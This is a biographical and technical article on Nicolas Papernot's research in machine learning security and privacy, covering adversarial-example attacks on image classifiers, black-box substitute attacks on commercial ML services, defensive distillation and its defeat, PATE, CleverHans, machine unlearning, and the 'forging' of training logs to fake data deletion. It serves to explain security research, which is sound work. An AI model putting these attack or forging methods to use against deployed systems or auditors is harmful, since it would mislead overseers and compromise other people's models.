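# Nicolas Papernot: career and research from Penn State to the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute

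## Education in France and doctoral research at Penn State, to 2018

Nicolas Papernot is a French-trained computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. He researches how people can fool systems that learn from examples, copy them or extract data from them, and how builders can prevent this. He is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and works at the Vector Institute, a Toronto organization that is one of Canada's three national AI institutes. He moved to Toronto in 2019, after a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) and a year at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

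Papernot earned a master's degree in engineering sciences from the École Centrale de Lyon, a French engineering school, and a master's in computer science and engineering from Penn State in 2016, according to *Nicolas Papernot*, an XPRIZE biography from his student years. He stayed at Penn State for his doctorate, supported by a Google PhD Fellowship in Security. The curriculum vitae of his supervisor, Patrick McDaniel, dates the degree to spring 2018. The University of Toronto describes his doctoral research as mapping the attack surface of machine learning, meaning the points at which an adversary can interfere, and inventing defences.

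McDaniel's group specialized in security rather than machine learning. It was known for work on smartphones, such as tools that track how Android apps handle private data, and McDaniel had led a study of voting equipment for the State of Ohio. From 2013 to 2018 he was also program manager of a cybersecurity research alliance with the US Army Research Laboratory, and the alliance funded part of Papernot's research. Papernot's early papers reflect the group's security background. They begin with the attacker's goals and knowledge, and they take some of their vocabulary from cryptography.

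### Classifiers and their attackers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Papernot's early papers often use one that identifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. It computes a probability for each of the ten digits and chooses the most probable one. It does this with layers of simple arithmetic units, and the connections between the units have adjustable numbers called weights. A network with many such layers is a deep neural network.

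Training sets the weights. Software runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, and computes a gradient, which shows how much the error would change if each weight alone rose slightly. The software then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network labels images that were not in the training set.

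An attacker can use the same calculation with the weights held fixed to compute how the output would change if a pixel changed. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used gradients in this way to alter a picture of a vehicle so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network labelled it an ostrich. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong.

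How serious this is depends on what the attacker knows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked attackers on five levels, from best to least informed. The first has both the training data and the full network. The second has the network and its weights, the third has only data similar to the training set, the fourth can submit chosen inputs and see the answers, and the fifth has only some input-output pairs collected by others. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, and black-box if the attacker can only query it and see its answers.

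During the doctorate, Papernot also studied how a model can reveal information about its training data, a separate danger from being fooled. A network that fits some training examples too closely tends to respond to them with unusual confidence, so someone who can query a model trained on hospital patients' records may be able to guess whether a particular person's record was in the data. Papernot worked on this problem with a method called PATE.

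### Choosing which pixels to change

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* appeared at a European security conference in 2016. Papernot and McDaniel wrote it with Z. Berkay Celik, another of McDaniel's doctoral students; Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin; Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon; and Ananthram Swami of the Army Research Laboratory.

They began with a simple example, a network of a few units trained to compute the logical AND of two numbers after rounding each to 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0.37), the network returns 0.11, correctly close to 0. When the second number rises to 0.43, the output jumps to 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0 and the correct answer is still 0. Elsewhere the output barely changes, so an attacker gains a lot by knowing where it changes sharply.

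To find them in a real network, the method computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, a table that mathematicians call the Jacobian. For a target label *t*, it gives each pixel *i* a score:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $F_t$ is the output for the target digit and the $F_j$ are the outputs for the other digits. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the rest. A high score means that brightening the pixel would raise the target's output and lower the combined output of the rest. The attack sets the highest-scoring pixels to full brightness, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 14.5% of the image. It works on pixels in pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions.

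Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 digits, targeting all nine wrong labels for each, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. The successful examples differed from the originals in 4.02% of their pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second to make. Earlier attacks had changed every pixel a little. Changing few features matters more for inputs such as program files, where an attacker cannot change everything without breaking the file.

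The team also asked 349 people, recruited online, to read original and altered digits. They read unaltered digits correctly 95.3% of the time and altered ones about 90% of the time, as long as no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed. The changed pixels were still visible as speckles.

### Attacking a model through its answers

The pixel-scoring attack needs the model's weights, which a company selling predictions over the internet keeps private. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that doesn't need them. McDaniel, Celik and Swami were again co-authors, along with Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher then at OpenAI. Goodfellow had earlier devised the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

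The attacker starts with a handful of inputs, sends them to the target model and records the labels that come back. On these pairs the attacker trains a substitute, a model of their own. The next batch of questions comes from the substitute. For each input *x*, the attacker adds a new one,

$$x + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for *x*, $J_F$ is the substitute's Jacobian and λ is the size of the step. In words, the attacker steps in the direction in which the substitute's output for that label is changing, since that is where more answers are most useful. Random noise had not worked when the team tried it. The set doubles with each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six. The substitute need not be accurate. It has to draw the borders between classes roughly where the target draws them.

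The attacker uses the substitute's weights to make adversarial examples, then sends them to the target. Many also fool the target, a property researchers call transferability, because models trained for the same task tend to share errors.

The team tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on data uploaded by the customer and did not reveal the network's design. MetaMind's digit reader was 94.97% accurate. The substitute was only 81.20% accurate, yet the digit reader mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on it. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the digit reader mislabelled 78.72% of the examples. After 800 queries to each, a model hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19% of adversarial examples and one hosted by Google mislabelled 88.94%.

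These numbers come from attacks on digit-reading models that the researchers had trained themselves on the companies' platforms, not on products that customers relied on. They told all three companies about the attacks. They also let each pixel change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change even if the digit stays legible. The same setting gave success rates between 64.24% and 69.03% against a traffic-sign network of their own. The experiments still showed that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it.

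In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the method to other kinds of model, including decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests and have no gradient to follow. They concluded that existing machine learning was vulnerable to such attacks regardless of its structure. The evidence was less clear for decision trees than for the other models. In the black-box paper, a neural network substitute agreed with a decision tree on 62.75% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other types of model. But the team's traffic-sign tests had shown that a less accurate substitute can produce attacks that transfer just as well.

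### Defensive distillation

In November 2015, the same month the pixel-scoring attack came out, the group also proposed a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted a technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed to compress large networks into small ones. Jha and Swami were co-authors again, with Xi Wu of Wisconsin.

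The defence works on the last step of the network, the softmax, which turns raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and uses it to relabel the training data, so a badly written 7 might be labelled "60% a 7, 40% a 1" instead of "7". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these softer labels, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 for use. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting individual examples too closely and to smooth out the steep places that attacks exploit.

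Papernot and colleagues reported that, at a temperature of 100, the defence cut the success rate of their own attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients that an attacker would use shrank by factors of up to 10<sup>30</sup>. They offered their theoretical account as a first step and not as a proof. However, they tested the defence against only one attack, which had not been designed with this defence in mind.

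### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, became the first to break the defence. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that it had disabled the attack without removing the weakness. A network trained at temperature 100 has its scores divided by 100, so it learns scores about 100 times larger. They measured a rise in the average size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. Once the temperature returns to 1, these large scores lead the softmax to assign one class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradients become so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero, and an attack that follows gradients fails. On this account, much of the enormous drop in gradients was an artefact of scale.

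Carlini and Wagner repaired the pixel-scoring attack by dividing the scores by *T* again before computing gradients and making two smaller changes. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network, so the defended network was no safer.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot's group had computed derivatives from the raw scores, because those taken after the softmax were too extreme to be reliable. But the group told Carlini and Wagner that its tests of distillation had used the softmax output, where the defence wipes out the gradient. Using the raw scores would not have changed the outcome, since that version of the attack also fails against distillation, though for a different reason. Still, the episode shows that a failed attack is weak evidence for a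 defence until someone has worked out why the attack failed.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added evidence in favor of the defense in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report dated 19 July. Distillation cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on digits from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The report did not address the modified attack.

In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) largely settled the question of whether distillation was an effective defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change: how many pixels differ, the overall distance, and the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Raising the temperature did not affect the size of the change their overall-distance attack needed. Distillation increased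 the average distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner judged the benefit marginal. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by building examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and transferring them to the distilled network. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after the same correction.

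The exchange seems to have been friendly. Carlini and Wagner thanked Papernot for discussing their implementation of the defence and ran his attack from CleverHans, the open-source testing library he had co-written.

Papernot's own black-box method also defeated distillation. In the 2017 conference version of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues reported that examples built on an undefended substitute fooled a distilled network at every temperature they tested. They called the general fault gradient masking. A defence with this fault hides the directions in which a model is sensitive without removing the sensitivity, and an attacker can recover those directions from another model. Adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, worked better when the changes in those examples were large enough. With changes of 0.3 per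 pixel in both training and attack, the black-box method succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel had conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that their defence "can now be evaded", and they proposed a different version. It leaves the temperature at 1 and adds an eleventh class for suspicious inputs. The defender runs the first network on each training image about 20 times, randomly switching off some of its units, and uses the variation in the scores to set the weight of that class in the image's training label. They tested the new version with an attack of Carlini and Wagner's type and with examples transferred from both defended and undefended substitutes, the two kinds of test that Carlini and Wagner had asked of anyone proposing a defence. Accuracy on digits was 97.28%, against 98.41% without the defence, and the network resisted most small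 changes. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary. It covered only handwritten digits, and the Carlini and Wagner attack still succeeded at some settings.

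## Private learning and the year at Google Brain, 2016 to 2019

Papernot began working on privacy with Google researchers while he was still a doctoral student studying attacks on classifiers. In 2016 Google chose him as one of 39 PhD Fellows from North America, Europe and the Middle East, for his research on attacks and defences. The fellowship paid his tuition and a stipend and gave him a mentor at the company, according to Penn State's *Computer science graduate student wins Google fellowship*. He also interned at Google, though the records give only approximate dates. According to his first privacy paper, from October 2016, he did the work at Google. He interned there in 2017 too, and a follow-up paper from February 2018 includes a credit for work at Google Brain.

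His co-authors on the first paper were Martín Abadi, Kunal Talwar and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Úlfar Erlingsson, a Google researcher in security and privacy. They started from attacks that extract training data. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, later a co-author of the pixel-scoring paper, and colleagues had used a classifier's output probabilities to recover individual faces from its training data. The Google group planned for a stronger attacker who can read all of a model's weights.

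### A limit on what one record can change

Removing names from data is not enough to protect people. In *Privacy and machine learning*, Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) give the example of film ratings that Netflix released without names. Researchers identified some customers by matching these ratings with ones the customers had posted publicly elsewhere.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the algorithm that processes the data. The algorithm has to make some random choices. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

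$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

*M* is the algorithm, here the whole procedure that trains a model. Epsilon (ε) measures how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference. At 0.1 it can multiply a probability by at most 1.105, at 2 by about 7.4, and at 8 by almost 3,000. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Each new result computed from the same data uses up more privacy, which researchers call spending a privacy budget.

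### Teachers, votes and a student

In October 2016, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a way to meet the definition of differential privacy, in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. PATE first splits the private data into non-overlapping parts, so a patient's record is in only one. It then trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part, using any training method.

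To label a new input, each teacher votes for a class. The software counts the votes, adds a random number to each count and releases only the winner:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\right\}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of votes for class *j*, and Lap(1/γ) is random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy. The main experiments used 250 teachers and γ = 0.05, which gives noise with a typical size of 20 votes.

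Suppose that 230 of the 250 teachers label a scan "healthy" and 20 label it "cancer". One patient's record can affect only one teacher. If that teacher changes its vote to "cancer", the count becomes 229 to 21. At this noise level, "healthy" wins 99.991% of the time in both cases, so someone who sees the answer learns almost nothing about the patient. A tie is riskier for the patient. Without noise, one changed vote would decide the result. With noise, moving from 125–125 to 126–124 in favor of "cancer" raises the chance of that label only from 50% to 52.5%. The patient still has some protection, but the label is almost random.

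Privacy loss is therefore smaller when the majority is clear, and the paper's analysis uses this. For 1,000 labels on one of the paper's tasks, a standard calculation that ignores the size of the majority gives a total ε of about 26, while the team's calculation, which uses the actual vote counts, gives 8.19. The team's calculation builds on the moments accountant, a method of tracking privacy loss that Abadi, Goodfellow, Talwar and others had published earlier that year. But the vote counts are private, so publishing the exact ε reveals a little about the data. The paper described how to add noise to the figure but reported it without noise.

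The teachers cannot be released because their weights may contain private details, and they can answer only a limited number of queries because each answer uses up more of the privacy budget. PATE therefore ends by training a student on public, unlabelled data, of which the teachers label only a small sample. The owner then publishes the student and can discard the teachers. Further queries to the student cause no additional privacy loss, and an attacker who reads its weights can at worst recover the noisy labels it learned from.

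The total ε is smaller when the student needs fewer labels, so the team helped the student learn from unlabeled images by using a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake images and the other tries to detect them. For handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 images and used labels for only 100 of them.

The average teacher, trained on about 240 digits, was 83.86% accurate, and the noisy vote was 93.18% accurate. The student reached 98.00% at ε = 2.04 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, compared with 99.18% for a network trained on all the data without privacy. The best earlier result, from a method that adds noise during training, was 97% at ε = 8. The student's score comes from only 1,000 test images, so the one-point lead in accuracy is less certain than the improvement in privacy.

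On photographs of house numbers, the student was 90.66% accurate, compared with 92.80% without privacy protection, but it needed 1,000 labels and ε rose to 8.19. That is a weak guarantee, because it allows one record to multiply the probability of some result by about 3,600. The actual leakage may be much smaller, since the analysis assumes that changing one record could completely change the answers of the teacher trained on it.

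The paper won a best paper award in April 2017 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. *Research at Google and ICLR 2017* (Goodfellow, 2017) lists it as one of two Google papers at the conference with that award.

### What the 2018 version improved

The first paper had tested PATE on image tasks with ten classes and very clean data. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a harder task, recognizing 150 printed symbols using 65 million private images. Some symbols were five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the labels were wrong. Shuang Song, then a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, shared first authorship with Papernot, and Erlingsson and Talwar were again among the co-authors.

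The team replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces far fewer extreme values. By the paper's rough estimate, when the leading class is ahead by four times the noise scale, Laplace noise changes the answer about 1.8% of the time and Gaussian noise about once in ten million.

They also allowed the teachers to refuse. Before answering, the software checks whether the largest vote count passes a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the teachers, and adds noise to this check as well. If the count falls short, the student gets no label. The refused questions are the ones that would have cost the most privacy, and their labels were the most likely to be wrong. The new version did better on both accuracy and privacy in all four tests:

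| Task | 2017 method: accuracy (ε) | 2018 method: accuracy (ε) | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% (2.04) | 98.5% (1.97) | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 90.7% (8.19) | 91.6% (4.96) | 92.8% |
| Census records | 83.0% (2.66) | 83.7% (1.90) | 85.0% |
| 150 symbols | 72.4% (4.3) | 75.5% (2.03) | 82.2% |

Another variant also skips questions when the student is confident and already agrees with the teachers. On the symbols, it reduced ε to 0.837, with an accuracy of 73.2%.

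Papernot and Goodfellow argued that privacy and learning often have the same goal, since a model that memorizes one patient's record exposes that patient and does worse on other patients. The results support this argument where the teachers agree. On the symbols, however, the private student was almost seven points less accurate than the model without privacy. Withholding labels when the teachers' vote is close also leaves the student with few labels for the hardest cases.

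PATE still needs public, unlabelled data that resemble the private data. This was easy in the experiments because the "public" images came from the same collections as the private ones, but a hospital may have no such data. The method also needs enough private data to train many teachers, 5,000 of them for the symbols. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the computing needed to train them among PATE's drawbacks. It also describes later variants that let people choose different levels of protection, whereas the original gives everyone the same level.

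### CleverHans and TensorFlow Privacy

Papernot was also building CleverHans, a free software library for testing models against adversarial examples. Its first technical report appeared in October 2016, the same month as PATE. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Goodfellow, who maintained the library with Papernot, compared the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

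The library gives researchers standard versions of the known attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that without them, a model may score well either because it is robust or because someone programmed the attack badly. By June 2018 the report had 26 authors, including Nicholas Carlini, who had broken Papernot's distillation defence. The library then contained eleven attacks, including Papernot's pixel-scoring method and one of Carlini and Wagner's. Its only defence was adversarial training. If a bug fix changed any benchmark result, the developers gave the next release a new major version number so that nobody would compare results from before and after the change.

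The report claimed too much in stating that a high score with CleverHans meant a model was robust. A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an adapted attack would find, as had happened with defensive distillation. In the talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) more carefully claimed robustness only to "the best known attacks".

Papernot also co-wrote TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library for training models with differential privacy in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. At each training step, the library limits how far any single example can move the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. Unlike PATE, this method requires changes to the training procedure, but it needs no teachers or public data. Papernot and Google colleagues also proposed a modular design that keeps those changes small and calculates the privacy guarantee in a separate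 part of the program. The calculation is easy to get wrong, and a mistake would invalidate the promised ε.

### The research scientist year

When Papernot finished his doctorate in 2018, he had a job waiting in Toronto, but he put it off for a year and went to California to work for Google Brain as a research scientist. He said in the university's *Q&A — Meet Professor Nicolas Papernot* (2019) that he worked on privacy in machine learning at Google Brain. He was there by October 2018, when he gave a keynote on applying long-established principles of secure computer design to machine learning.

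In February 2019 he published a paper with two Google Brain colleagues, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, whose distillation technique he had adapted for his defence. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, studied how a network arranges its inputs internally. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The paper measures how mixed together the classes are:

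$$\ell=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

For each of *b* points, the fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour $x_j$ belongs to the same class, with nearer neighbours more likely to be chosen. *T* sets how much distance matters. A high ℓ means the classes are mixed.

Frosst and colleagues found that rewarding a classifier for mixing classes in its hidden layers slightly improved its accuracy, even though it has to separate the classes in the end. Average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits and from 89.71% to 89.90% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They suggested that mixing encourages the early layers to find features that several classes share.

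The gains were small, and the team had deliberately used simple networks that performed worse than the best available. The results on unfamiliar inputs were more useful for security. Papernot and McDaniel had proposed checking a prediction by finding the training examples closest to the input in the network's internal representations. If few of them belong to the predicted class, the prediction is suspect. This check estimated uncertainty better on networks trained to mix classes, including for adversarial examples.

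Papernot also worked with Goodfellow, Carlini and others on MixMatch, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and blends those examples with the labelled ones for training. The team showed that MixMatch could improve the trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

Papernot moved to Toronto in the autumn of 2019 but kept a part-time tie to Google. He supervised or co-supervised Google interns in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and a later paper he wrote with a Google researcher, on privacy when choosing training settings, won another ICLR award in 2022. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023. The latest dated evidence of the tie is Papernot's homepage from about April 2026, which read "I continue to spend time at Google DeepMind" but gave no job title or hours. Google's research site still had a profile page for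 him in late November 2026, but it listed no role or dates, so it does not confirm that the tie continued.

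## Building a research group in Toronto, 2019 to 2025

In the autumn of 2019, Papernot joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and the Vector Institute as a faculty member. That year, CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, appointed him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a funded research post at the Vector Institute. The university recruited him under the federal Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, according to U of T Engineering's *Professor Nicolas Papernot elected to the Royal Society of Canada's College*.

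He also holds posts in the Department of Computer Science and the Faculty of Law. The law appointment seems to have come later, since Farrell's university announcement in September 2023 mentioned only the two departments (Farrell, 2023). The University of Toronto's *Appointments and Status Changes Report* (2025) gives 1 July 2025 as the date of his tenure and promotion to associate professor. The engineering, law and CIFAR profiles that call him an assistant professor are out of date.

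### The people in the lab

The group is called the CleverHans Lab, after the testing library. Its first big project, on deleting data from trained models, had six student authors who shared credit equally. One was Varun Chandrasekaran, a doctoral student visiting from the University of Wisconsin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Another was Christopher Choquette-Choo, then an undergraduate in engineering science, who went on to Google DeepMind and then OpenAI. David Lie, a computer security professor at Toronto, was also a co-author and has co-supervised three doctoral students with Papernot.

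Adam Dziedzic joined the group as a postdoctoral fellow in 2020, and Franziska Boenisch, a research intern, became a postdoctoral fellow in 2022. They worked with Papernot on federated learning, in which several parties train one model and share updates to its weights instead of their data. The group showed that those updates can still leak the data. Both left in 2023 and are now assistant professors at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

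Ilia Shumailov had published with Papernot before becoming a postdoctoral fellow in 2021. In one of their joint papers, the attacker changes only the order in which the model receives the training data, not the data itself. This can slow learning, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that is not in the data. Shumailov later moved to Google DeepMind. Anvith Thudi joined as a mathematics undergraduate and began a doctorate in 2022, supervised by Papernot and Chris Maddison. Around April 2026, Papernot's homepage listed 18 current students, interns and postdocs.

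### Making a model forget

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. Deleting a record's effect on a neural network is harder than deleting the record from a database, because every step of training starts from the weights the previous steps produced, so a record used early on affects everything after it. Nobody has a practical way to calculate that effect and subtract it.

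Differential privacy does not solve the problem, because it only limits each record's influence, and a limit of zero would prevent the model from learning anything. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of possible models as never having trained on it. They compare distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on identical data give different weights.

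Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard but takes a lot of computation. The team's method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), also meets it but limits how much of the training has to be redone. It divides the data much as PATE does, but without the noise or the student model.

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer records. It divides them at random into five shards of 20,000 and trains a separate model on each. To classify a new input, the company takes a majority vote of the five models. When a customer asks for deletion, the company removes the record from its shard and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 19,999. The other four models were not trained on the record and stay as they are, so the company does about a fifth of the work of retraining on all the remaining records.

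Slicing saves a little more. The company splits each shard into five slices of 4,000 and trains in stages, first on slice one, then on slices one and two, and so on, saving the weights after each stage. If the record is in slice four, the company reloads the weights saved after slice three and repeats only the last two stages. Those are the longest stages, so this saves only 40% of the work on that shard. The average saving across all positions of the record is never more than a third.

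The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If the company waits for *K* requests and handles them together, the expected number of records it must retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

where *N* is the number of records and *S* the number of shards. With five shards, five requests already mean retraining on about 67,000 of the 100,000 records, because they usually fall in several different shards. Fifteen requests mean about 96,500, and the company might as well start again. Bourtoule and colleagues give this as a rule of thumb: sharding helps while there are fewer than three requests per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the cost of simultaneous requests among the method's main limitations.

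More shards would speed up retraining, but each model would then learn from less data. The main experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of 250,000 shopping records, the method handled eight deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. The team measured these speed-ups by the number of records to be retrained on, not in hours, and checked that the two rise together.

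The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36 times. Accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even when the right class only had to be among the model's top five guesses, because each shard had too few examples of each class. On a different task, with 100 classes, the team recovered most of the loss by starting from a model already trained on public images. With ten shards, the gap in top-five accuracy was then under one point. This method works only if nobody asks for their data to be deleted from the public images.

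The deletions in these tests made up about 0.003% of each dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues argued that this was more than enough, since figures from Google suggested a rate closer to one in a million. A company that has just misused its customers' data could face far more deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggested grouping people who are likely to request deletion in small shards, which reduces the retraining needed, but they warned that this could make the model less fair to those people.

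An attacker who can query a model before and after a record is deleted can compare the answers and guess whose record is gone. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes a test of such an attack on SISA with five shards. The attack worked less well there, probably because one record has little effect on the combined answer of five models. Researchers still build on SISA, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove an entire class of images.

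### Can anyone check?

The 2019 paper assumed that the company was honest. The group dropped that assumption in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). They asked how a company could prove to an outsider that it had unlearned a record, and concluded that the outsider cannot tell from the finished model alone.

Thudi and colleagues build their argument on Shumailov's work on data order. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and many different batches have almost the same average. A dishonest company can therefore edit its training log, replacing each batch that contained the deleted record with one that didn't but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. The log then describes a training run that never used the record and ends at the existing model, so the company can claim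 to have "unlearned" the record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it works on standard models and datasets.

They compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another lent an identical brick that is still in the box, the builder can return that one and leave the castle intact.

This was a serious problem for approximate unlearning methods, which adjust the weights directly and take less computation than retraining. Their developers usually judged success by how close the adjusted weights came to a retrained model's. If the same weights can come from data with or without the record, that closeness does not prove that the record was unlearned. Thudi and colleagues said that this invalidated all existing approximate methods. That claim is too strong if it means that the methods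 do not reduce a record's influence, but the result does undermine the usual evidence that they do. Forged steps also match only up to a small error, so whether a forgery succeeds depends on how much error the auditor accepts. Auditors have to accept some, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

SISA survives this criticism only if the company actually runs it, so Thudi and colleagues wanted outside audits of the procedure. They suggested verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a given program correctly. Papernot and others later developed such a scheme in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*. Cruz (2026), in *Professor Nicolas Papernot wins the 2025 Steacie Prize*, cites the group's work on proving deletion to users as one of Papernot's main contributions.

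### What deletion cannot do for policy

By then lawmakers and companies hoped to use unlearning not only for privacy requests but also to remove copyrighted characters from image generators, or knowledge of dangerous chemistry from chatbots. Papernot, Choquette-Choo and Shumailov were among more than 30 computer scientists and lawyers who argued against these hopes in a position paper, first posted in December 2024 and presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

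*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that people often confuse. Removal means that chosen training data no longer affect the model's weights. Suppression means that the model no longer produces certain outputs, for example because a filter blocks them. Neither guarantees the other. A model with a filter still contains whatever it learned, and a model retrained without a particular phone number can still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

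Their best evidence is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. A few personal photographs in the training data happened to show the character, and the model can still draw him. Developers could remove those photographs too, but it is unclear where they should stop. A deletion algorithm needs a list of records, and a developer who wants to remove Spiderman would have to decide whether that list includes photographs of children in Halloween costumes.

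The same problem arises in privacy. Suppose a developer removes everything about one patient but keeps the records of similar patients. If a user then types in the patient's age and address, the model may correctly guess the illness. People can also use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose, even when the developer controls the model's outputs.

Bogen and colleagues agree that methods like SISA do remove the chosen data. But a developer has to adopt them before training begins, so they cannot help with existing models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and they are very expensive for models of that size. Lawyers still disagree about whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and they ask judges and policymakers to treat it as one imperfect measure that a company can take in good faith.

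### Model collapse

Shumailov also led the group's study of what happens when models learn from the output of other models. As AI-written text spreads online, training data collected from the web will contain more of it. Shumailov, Papernot, Zakhar Shumaylov, Yiren Zhao, Yarin Gal and Ross Anderson posted a first version of the work in 2023 as *The Curse of Recursion*, and *Nature* published it in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

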